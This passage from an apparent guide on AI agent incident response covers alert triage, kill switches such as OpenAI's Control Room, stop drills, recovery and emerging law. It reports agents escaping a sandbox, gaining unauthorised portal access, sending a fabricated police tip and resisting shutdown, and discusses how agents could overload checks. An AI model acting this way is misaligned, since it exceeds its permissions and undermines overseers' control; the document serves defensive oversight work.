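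The reviewer's 5% false positive rate has to be measured on actions that the first stage flagged. These are harder to judge than ordinary actions, so a vendor's rate for ordinary traffic would overstate the second stage's accuracy. The share of alerts that are real also depends on how many actions are harmful. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions were harmful, the first stage alone would produce 900 real alerts and 495 false ones, and most alerts would deserve immediate attention.

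Too many alerts can cause a team to miss the real ones. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* describes two security tests, neither involving AI agents, in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations whose systems raised similar alerts. One organisation lost the real alerts among false and trivial ones, and its staff closed one real alert as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the affected server. The other knew what normal activity looked like and isolated the affected computers within 20 minutes.

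An alert about an agent should name the agent's owner and current task. It should also arrive where staff already look, since SC Media warns that a separate monitoring system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches".

### Four parts of the response time

The time from a harmful action to the end of the harm has four parts:

response time = detection + acknowledgement + decision + execution

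Detection ends when the monitor raises an alert, and acknowledgement ends when someone takes responsibility for the alert. The decision is the choice to stop the agent or let it continue. Execution lasts until the agent can no longer act.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's network restrictions. It had been trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It sent the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

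Press accounts of OpenAI's report allow a rough division of the response:

| Part | Time in the September incident |
|---|---|
| Detection | About 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot |
| Acknowledgement | Within 3 minutes of the alert |
| Decision and execution | More than 2 hours |

The first two times are in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. The accounts differ on when the final delay began. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counts two and a half hours from the alert, while Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, appears to count from when the agent got online. On either count, decision and execution took almost nine-tenths of the response time.

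OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. NDTV quotes the company as saying this failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff eventually shut the run down by hand. OpenAI has since introduced a system that can stop a run within 35 seconds of an instruction, but that doesn't help while staff are unsure whether to stop the run. In June, on-call staff had also let a run continue after they found the agents' improvised message board.

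Suppose a faulty agent at the shop pays an improper $190 refund to a different customer every five minutes. It would pay out $570 by the time someone acknowledged the alert after 18 minutes, and $5,700 in two and a half hours. A clear rule about when to stop the agent could prevent more than 20 of these refunds, while halving the detection time would prevent one or two.

OpenAI's review also found problems in how people and software interpreted alerts. Mediafax reports that the monitor had given some similar cases a lower severity than OpenAI expected. In others, the agent's requests had left the sandbox but were treated as failed attempts to get out because the agent had not found the information it was looking for. An alert could avoid this confusion by reporting separately whether a request left the network and whether it achieved anything.

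In other incidents, detection was the slowest part. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government after another 30 days. Faster decision-making would not have helped during the first 54 days, because nobody had detected the access.

### When to stop automatically

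Participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An automatic stop removes the delay for acknowledgement and decision but also acts on false alarms. If p is the probability that an alert is real, H is the harm an agent would do while waiting for a person, and C is the cost of a false stop, stopping automatically is worthwhile when

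p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a manager at the shop takes half an hour to respond. The faulty agent would pay six more refunds in that time, so H is $1,140. A false stop costs $50 in delays and extra work. If the shop's alerts were as reliable as those of the first-stage monitor above, an automatic stop would prevent an expected loss of about $20 per alert and cost about $49. With both stages, it would prevent a loss of about $279 and cost about $38. The second stage makes automatic stops worthwhile because a smaller share of the alerts are false.

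Some signals are reliable enough to act on without a second stage. An agent in a sandbox that should have no internet access has no legitimate reason to contact an outside chatbot, so a confirmed connection justifies an immediate stop. In September, OpenAI reasonably expected the run to stop automatically, but its staff also needed to know what to do if it didn't. A prominent message that the run was still active, with an instruction to shut it down, might have prevented much of the confusion.

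A false stop can cost much more than $50. It may waste expensive computing work from a long training run, and if it halts a refund agent between recording a refund and paying it, the customer is left without the money and the shop's records are wrong.

Saul (2026), who leads the incident response team for AWS customers, advises companies to prepare a decision tree for containment before an incident, showing what they can isolate without breaking live services and how much damage doing nothing would cause. For the shop, the first automatic response could hold all outgoing refunds while the agent continues to read emails and draft replies. This prevents further losses with little inconvenience to honest customers, and the manager can then choose between a full stop and a return to normal.

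The shop could also set a deadline, so that the software stops the agent if nobody has made a decision within ten minutes of a serious alert. The manager still has time to dismiss a false alarm, but a faulty agent no longer runs for another two hours while someone decides what to do.

### The US guide to incident response

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published guidance on such decisions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting. Because of an executive order on official language, the agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision,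 though the agencies say some practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

The guide defines an SI control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Unauthorised financial transactions can count, so the guide would cover a refund agent that found a way around the $200 limit on its own.

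The definition excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, because the agencies treat these as instructed by the attacker. The distinction helps researchers study how agents behave without outside manipulation, but is of little use to the shop during an incident. A manager who sees improper refunds going out may not know for hours whether a hidden instruction caused them, and should stop the agent in either case.

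#### Preparation and exercises

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their security. Operators should write a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. They should also have mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", though the agencies give no time limit.

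The agencies also recommend clear indicators and severity scores, so that staff don't have to invent criteria during an incident, and a channel through which outsiders can report problems. Operators should run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. In one drill, the shop could have a test agent propose improper refunds through a dummy payment account, then time all four parts. In a useful variation, the shop would disable the automatic stop without telling the manager, recreating the situation at OpenAI in September.

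#### Evidence

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises practices for preserving and checking evidence. Operators should preserve model weights, saved training states, environments and logs, including rejected tool calls, as far as an investigation needs them. Logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the agent's should cross-check them to reduce the risk that an investigating model shares the agent's blind spots.

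The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, but deleting an environment after each task can destroy evidence unless the operator stores the logs elsewhere. Keeping logs for a long time may breach privacy commitments, and The National Law Review advises companies to resolve that conflict before an incident.

#### Containment and restart

According to the same summary, operators should automatically shut down the affected trajectories, pause similar agents and check whether those agents were involved. They should also revoke any credentials the agent accessed and rebuild compromised environments. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown policies should cover failures of the monitor as well as misbehaviour by the agent. Under such a policy, an operator would stop or pause an agent when its monitor goes offline, even if the agent has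 done nothing suspicious.

Before a restart, operators should test the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms, and replay the incident to check whether the improved controls would have caught it. A model in training needs extra care, because a badly designed recovery could reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident or make it harder to detect. After the September incident, OpenAI avoided part of this problem by deciding not to resume training the model involved.

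#### Criticism

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that NIST's guide neglects the outside organisations that agents harm. He estimates that about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The guide does include practices for notifying affected parties, but these organisations also need their own ways to detect agents run by others. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

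He also points out that the monitoring practices cover the model, harness, computer and network but omit the identity systems that issue logins and permissions. His company has a commercial interest in identity monitoring, but the criticism is reasonable because identity logs, like the payment provider's records, do not depend on the agent's transcript.

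## How a kill switch stops an agent

The shop's manager can't stop the refund agent with a single off button because the agent's parts run in different places. The harness runs on one of the shop's computers, the model runs in its provider's data centre, and refunds go through a payment provider. A kill switch can cut any of the connections between these parts, but each cut leaves something else running.

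### The points of interruption

| Cut | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harness process | The agent's loop, and with it any new tool calls | Subagents on other computers, programs the agent started, requests it has already sent |
| Access to the model | New decisions | The harness, the current tool call, scripts the agent wrote earlier |
| Credentials | New requests that need the cancelled login or key | The agent's reasoning, its other tools, requests that a service has already accepted |
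| Network access | New traffic to and from the agent's computer | Programs on that computer, outside services working on earlier requests |
| Ability to relaunch | Later runs | The current run |

An operating system can end the harness process in two ways. It can send a request for the program to save its work and exit, or it can end the program by force. A good kill switch sends the request first, waits a few seconds and then uses force. Summer Yue stopped her OpenClaw agent by killing its processes, but that may not be enough on a server with a supervisor, a program that restarts other software after a crash. The supervisor may restart the agent within seconds unless staff also send it the stop command.

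Cutting access to the model stops the agent from making new decisions even if the harness has bugs. But some harnesses switch to a second model when the first is unavailable, so the shop has to block the backup as well.

Cancelling the payment key is the most direct way to stop refunds, because the payment provider then rejects new requests on its own servers. But some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without contacting whoever issued it, so a cancelled token still works until it expires. That takes at most five minutes for a short-lived refund token but could take months for one with a distant expiry date.

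A network cut also blocks connections that nobody knew about. It may block the logs and remote login that staff need during the incident, so they should have a separate way to reach the computer. A network cut doesn't stop a coding agent from deleting files on its own disk.

The shop should cancel the payment key first, because money is hard to recover once a customer has it. Staff can then stop the harness and any subagents, and disable the schedule that starts the agent each morning.

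### Pausing, throttling and read-only mode

A full stop also interrupts useful work. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* says a stop could leave a software migration, a customer's request or a report half finished. It also reports Check Point's warning that people may try to bypass controls that interrupt them too readily. Check Point sells steering as the alternative, but there are also milder ways to stop an agent.

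To pause an agent, the harness lets the current tool call finish, saves the trajectory and sends nothing more to the model. Pausing is a sensible default when staff are unsure. OpenAI expects its teams to pause flagged activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. The harness should repeat its checks before resuming. If a hidden instruction caused the problem, the saved trajectory still contains it, so staff should start a new session instead.

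A throttle limits how fast the agent can act. A faulty agent that pays an improper $190 refund every five minutes pays out $2,280 an hour. A limit of two refunds an hour cuts the loss to $380 an hour. That limit allows 48 refunds a day, which could in principle cover the 40 or so the shop normally issues. But improper refunds would use up part of the limit, and honest customers would have to wait.

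In read-only mode, the enforcement point refuses every call that would change something. The refund agent could still look up orders and draft replies for staff to send. This mode is easiest to set up if the shop already has a read-only login to swap for the normal one. It does not prevent leaks if the agent can contact outside websites, since even a request to read a page sends some information out.

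Several vendors sell kill switches for AI agents. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Straiker's product can suspend an agent, withdraw its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. Trust3 AI's product can automatically stop an agent whose security score falls below a set threshold.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's Control Room works by cutting access to the model. The company announced it on 9 November 2026, when it was already running across OpenAI's research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it handles a research job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation:

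1. Registration: when a researcher starts the job, its code requests a unique job ID from Control Room.
2. Safety case: if the job involves models acting as agents, it needs an approved safety case.
3. Authorisation: whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. Termination: if a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends Control Room a termination request with the ID, and Control Room records the job as terminated.
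5. Denial: the engines refuse all further requests from that job.

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that OpenAI can use a job ID to stop one job on every engine without interrupting other jobs. Shutting down an engine would interrupt any other jobs it was serving, and the target job might continue elsewhere, because one job may use several models on different engines.

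The shop could build a small version by putting a function like this on a server between its agents and their model:

```python
def ask_model(job_id, prompt):
    if registry.status(job_id) != "active":
        raise JobStopped(job_id)
    return provider.generate(prompt)
```

The registry lists each job and whether it may run. If the registry is unavailable, the status check returns an error and the function ends before it contacts the model provider, so the control fails closed. Only this server should hold the key to the model provider, because an agent with the key could send its requests directly.

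#### The 35-second maximum

OpenAI says Control Room prevents further output within 35 seconds of receiving a stop order. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, which OpenAI needs because its engines handle so many requests. An engine that relies on a stored authorisation can keep serving a job briefly after the job is terminated. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

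In 35 seconds, a model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 tokens, enough for several tool calls. If one job included 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, together they could produce 4.2 million tokens. The 35-second limit also doesn't include the time before anyone gives the order, which made up most of the delay in September.

#### Failing closed

If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines deny all requests until it is available again. The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says this rule already applied to frontier model research at the time of the announcement and would cover other research within days.

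The drawback is that one broken service can halt all of this research at once. But failing open would be riskier. In early July, OpenAI's agents overloaded its package service until it failed. If Control Room failed open, agents could remove the check by overloading it in the same way.

#### Why the check is in the inference layer

A check on requests to the models works even if an experiment's own code is broken. OpenAI could instead have required every experiment to contain its own stop function, but many researchers write and change that code, and a bug could disable the function. Requests to the models pass through far fewer programs, which are more uniform and centrally managed.

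This fits James Anderson's requirement that a system always invoke its reference monitor, provided nobody runs a model outside Control Room. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously searches for such runs, using both agents and conventional programs.

#### What Control Room leaves to other controls

Control Room does not detect misbehaviour. A monitor or a person has to do that and send the stop order.

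Cutting off an agent's access to its model does not end the program that calls the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a research process may keep running after it loses authorisation, although it gets no more output from the model. A script the agent started earlier could therefore keep copying or deleting files.

Control Room also does not reverse past actions. Cutting off the model in July would not have removed the code that OpenAI's agents had already run on Hugging Face's systems. Control Room has no control over other companies' models, such as the public chatbot that an OpenAI agent reached in September.

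According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often the system has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. OpenAI's products run on separate infrastructure, which already has its own systems for taking models offline.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sells a kill switch for agents that run inside other companies. An authorised administrator triggers the stop, and the software records it in an audit trail.

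TechRadar reports that CrowdStrike's kill switch stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". A gateway is a server that relays requests between an agent and other systems, and an endpoint is a computer, such as the one the agent runs on. But Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that the switch is available immediately and can end an agent where it runs. Both accounts could be accurate if CrowdStrike already sells the switch but has not finished the part that works on endpoints.

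| Function | Status at launch |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent at the gateway | Available |
| Stop the agent on its own computer | Planned, according to TechRadar |
| Prevent a relaunch on chosen computers | Announced, without a separate date |
| Cut the agent's access to the company's network | Announced, without a separate date |

A stop at the gateway blocks only requests that go through it. It would miss the shop's second refund agent if that agent's older system connected directly to the payment provider. Preventing an agent from relaunching on a particular computer probably depends on software on that computer, so a buyer should test this function before relying on it.

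A monitor can send a stop order directly to Control Room, while CrowdStrike leaves the decision to a person, which slows the response. Neither TechRadar nor Cybernews gives a figure for how quickly CrowdStrike's switch works.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, told Cybernews that operators with a kill switch still have to work out when to use it. He thinks the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this argument, but identifying the right agent is a real problem. If the shop's two agents share a login, the manager cannot cancel the faulty agent's access without stopping the other one.

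### The NCSC's advice on emergency stops

In interim advice on agents published on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) states that organisations should "always be able to ‘pull the plug’ and halt autonomous AI agent activity immediately". According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warns that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between agents and the systems that run their models.

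The advice applies whether an incident is "detected or reported", so an outsider's complaint can be a reason to stop an agent. To make such reports easier, the NCSC encourages organisations to help third parties trace autonomous activity, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. Hugging Face might have contacted OpenAI sooner in July if the agents' traffic had carried such labels, although agents that break other rules might also remove them.

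Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs its model where possible. Separation makes it easier to cut off the model. If the shop ran all three on one computer, an agent that gained control of it could interfere with attempts to cut off the model.

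The NCSC counts every credential an agent can reach, including keys and logged-in sessions, as part of the agent's potential "blast radius". Staff can use a list of these credentials to see what to revoke in an emergency. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene.

The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other agencies, is more restrictive and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This restriction would limit the harm if an agent were stopped too late, but it arguably rules out an agent with a payment key.

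### Stopping in the middle of a refund

Suppose the manager stops the refund agent at 14:05. The agent has just requested a $180 refund from the payment provider, and the payment is pending. An email confirming the refund is in the mail server's queue, and a subagent on another computer is handling two similar claims.

| Unfinished work | If staff stop only the main agent | What staff should do |
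|---|---|---|
| Pending payment | The provider may complete it | Ask the provider for its status and cancel it if necessary |
| Queued email | The mail server sends it at 14:15 | Hold it until they know whether the customer will get the money |
| Active subagent | It continues with its own credentials | Stop it and check what it has done since 14:05 |

Staff should first stop the subagent, which can still start new refunds, and then hold the email. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

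The refund's status may also be missing from the shop's records. If the switch stopped the harness after it sent the refund request but before the reply arrived, the log contains a request without a result. The payment provider may have paid the customer, or it may never have received the request. After a restart, the agent may refund the customer twice if it tries again, or leave them unpaid if it assumes the refund went through.

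#### Idempotent actions

An action is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent. Adding $180 to a customer's balance is not, because doing it twice adds $360.

The shop can make refunds idempotent if its payment provider supports idempotency keys. The harness gives each intended refund a unique key, such as `C-3301-refund-1`, and stores the key before sending the request. The provider records the key with the result. If it receives another request with the same key, it returns the original result without paying again.

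Every attempt at the same refund has to use the same key. If the harness created a new key for each attempt, the provider would treat a retry as a separate refund. Providers may also delete old keys, so after a long stop, staff should check the payment record before anyone retries the refund.

#### Compensating transactions

A compensating transaction is a new action that counteracts one that has already finished. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) described a systematic way to use such transactions in *Sagas*, a paper on databases. They split a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and prepared a compensating step for each, written C₁, C₂ and so on. If the task stops after step j and cannot continue, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

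T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

| Step in the refund | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| T₁: Reserve $180 from the refund budget | C₁: Release the reservation |
| T₂: Mark the order as refunded | C₂: Restore the earlier status |
| T₃: Pay the customer | C₃: Ask the customer to return the money |
| T₄: Send a confirmation | C₄: Send a correction |

If the agent stops after T₂, the shop can run C₂ and C₁, and the customer notices only a delay. After T₃, reversing the refund depends on the customer's goodwill. If the refund was proper, staff should finish the task by sending the confirmation. It therefore helps to put steps that are hard to reverse as late as possible.

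Compensation does not restore the earlier state. A customer who reads the confirmation may spend the money before the correction arrives. Some actions have no good compensation. The shop can replace a leaked password, but it cannot take back a leaked customer list.

The harness should record each step before starting it, so that staff know where the task stopped. The compensating steps should also be idempotent, because a fault could interrupt the recovery. A fixed program or an employee should carry them out, not the stopped agent.

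Recovery can involve other organisations. When a model took an unsanctioned action during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the institute notified GitHub, the developer platform that the model had accessed. GitHub could not have known what to check just because the test had ended.

Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who may stop an agent and who may approve a restart. Technical staff know how to disconnect a system, while business staff know what an interruption would affect. Before approving a restart, the shop's manager should check that no payment has an unknown status, the records are correct and no old task is still scheduled.

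### Stop drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before an agent gets access to any real system. The drill tests whether an agent has lost its access and stopped all activity after receiving an order to stop. Agents should take part as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together, as happened in July.

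The shop could run its refund agent and a subagent with a dummy payment account and stop them at different moments:

- while the main agent is waiting for an email
- just after it sends a refund request but before the reply arrives
- while the subagent is working and the main agent is idle.

Staff should take the results from the payment account and the mail server, because the agent's dashboard may miss activity elsewhere. They should record the time between the stop order and the last request either system received. They should then try the cancelled credentials, wait past the next scheduled start, and restart the agent to see whether it pays any refund twice.

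The drill should also test a lost connection between the switch and the agent's computer. The shop can handle this with a lease, which is a permission to run that expires unless a central service renews it. With a 60-second lease, the agent's credentials or model access stop working within a minute if the connection fails. A short network fault would also stop the agent, so the shop has to choose between a quick stop and fewer interruptions.

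A few successful drills are weak evidence that the switch is reliable. A switch that fails 14% of the time would still pass 20 independent drills in a row about 5% of the time. The shop should repeat the drills, especially after a change to the harness, model or credentials.

### Why the stop should not depend on the agent's consent

Training an agent to accept a stop is useful because a cooperative agent can save its work and list unfinished actions. But the stop also has to work when the agent does not cooperate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine has a reason to accept a human's decision.

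In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how valuable it would be to a human. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who then allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is the best result for the human, who knows the action's value.

If U is the action's value, the expected results are:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
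| Act | E[U] |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Defer | E[max(U, 0)] |

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly informed human would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to the human is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

The advantage of deferring comes from the robot's uncertainty. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring is worth 10p:

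| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer | Advantage of deferring over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain, rightly or wrongly, that the action is good expects to gain nothing by deferring, so even a small disadvantage to waiting gives it a reason to act at once.

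Human error has a similar effect. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, the value of deferring becomes

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

With an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 6.8 and is still the best choice. When the error rate is one in three, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the human. This threshold is lower when the robot is more confident. If p is 0.95, acting is better than deferring once the human's error rate exceeds about 9.5%.

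The type of error matters too, because deferring becomes worse than acting only if the human blocks enough good actions. If the human allows every action, deferring is worth 4, the same as letting the robot act. In Anthropic's study, hired testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the human in the game blocked that share of bad actions and allowed all the good ones, deferring would be worth about 4.5.

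Language models are not built to calculate these values, so the game does not predict how a particular agent will behave. It also assumes that the robot wants what the human wants, which nobody can guarantee for a language model. Even if it does, the robot may have no reason to accept a stop if it is too sure of itself or expects the human to make mistakes. Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed not to.

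The shop should therefore keep the switch out of the agent's reach. The agent's login should not have permission to change the registry, restore a cancelled key or edit the schedule that starts the agent. Cancelling the key at the payment provider also keeps the switch out of reach, because the provider rejects the next refund whatever the agent does.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI can refuse requests to its models because it runs the systems that answer them. When a developer releases a model openly, it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and run a copy without contacting the developer, so the developer never receives a request it could refuse.

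The developer can remove the download page and stop running the model on its own servers, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers. It could add a required check to the software that comes with the model, but whoever runs that software can remove the check. Gulf News therefore advises that any promise of a shutdown should explain its limits. The same advice applies to laws requiring kill switches.

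An agent that uses an open model can still have a working kill switch. If the shop ran its refund agent on its own copy of the model, it could end the process, cancel the agent's credentials and cut off its network access. The shop could not shut down a fraudster's copy that was sending it false claims about torn coats. It could block the sender, and the fraudster's email or cloud provider could close the fraudster's account, but the fraudster could then start the same model somewhere else.

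## What laws and government guidance require

For now, the shop can choose most of its own controls. The EU has passed binding rules on logging, oversight and stopping, but they do not apply yet and will cover only some systems. The US kill-switch proposals are not law, and the government guidance is voluntary.

| Text | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
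| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Bill, not law |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | Bill, not law |
| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | Binds state agencies, not AI companies |
| California's November recommendations | Not binding until the legislature acts |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Voluntary guidance |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance |

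The incident guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA and the NCSC's advice on emergency stops are voluntary too.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has detailed duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and the new dates depend on the type of system:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, border control | 2 December 2027 |
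| Products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components, if they need an outside safety assessment | Certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system put on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception. Companies change agents often, so many older agents may come under the duties.

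Annex III does not list paying refunds, so the refund agent is probably not high-risk. But suppose the shop has staff in the EU and sets up another agent to rank job applications. Annex III covers filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some narrow tasks, such as putting CVs into a standard format, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants is likely to involve profiling.

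The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the shop buys a hiring agent, it is the deployer. But if it uses a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, it can become the provider under Article 25 and take on a much longer list of duties.

#### Logging, oversight and deployers' duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The Act does not set a log format, and it lists specific fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance.

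Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
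- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

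A deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

#### What the controls contribute

| Duty | Control that helps | What the shop still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Record events | The policy engine's decision log and the agent's transcripts | That the logs cover the events that matter, including actions that bypass the engine |
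| Notice anomalies | A monitor | That someone competent reads the alerts |
| Override or reverse the output | Approval before a rejection goes out | That the reviewer sees enough of the application to disagree |
| Stop the system | A kill switch | That the agent halts in a safe state |
| Keep logs for six months | A retention rule | That keeping them is compatible with data protection law |

The fourth row rules out some otherwise effective kill switches. Killing the hiring agent's process takes a second, but it may leave half the applicants with a rejection email and the rest with no record of a decision. To reach a safe state, the shop probably has to hold outgoing emails and mark unfinished applications for a person to review.

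The shop needs to set a retention period for each agent separately. Deleting emails and photos after 60 days may suit the refund agent, but the shop would probably breach Article 26 if it deleted the hiring agent's logs that soon.

Besides having the controls in the table, the provider must manage risks, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and then assess whether the whole system conforms to the Act. The controls alone would not prove compliance. A hiring agent could log every step and stop on command, for example, but still rank women lower because of its training data.

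Human oversight also has to be effective. If approval fatigue leads the manager to approve rejections by reflex, the shop has a logged approval step but hardly any oversight. Software that collects compliance evidence, such as Microsoft's toolkit, can record that the manager clicked "approve", but not whether they read the application.

### The US proposals

The proposals in Congress and California differ mainly in who holds the switch.

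| Proposal | Who must be able to stop what | Who may order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | Large AI companies, their most expensive systems | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Senate bill | Sellers of advanced AI models in the US, their own models | The company itself |
| California's order | Nobody yet, since it only asks for recommendations | Nobody |
| California's recommendations | Developers of large AI systems, their own models | State officials, if the developer does not act |

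#### The House bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover a company that runs an AI system developed using more than $100 million worth of computing, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

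A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include:

- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
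- a system that hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where practicable. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

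Under the bill, a credible risk could trigger the gradual measures that the department may require of companies, such as slowing a model down, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Three of the four types of incident above require no actual damage, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster. The bill's text is still narrower than the description given by Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who praises it for letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

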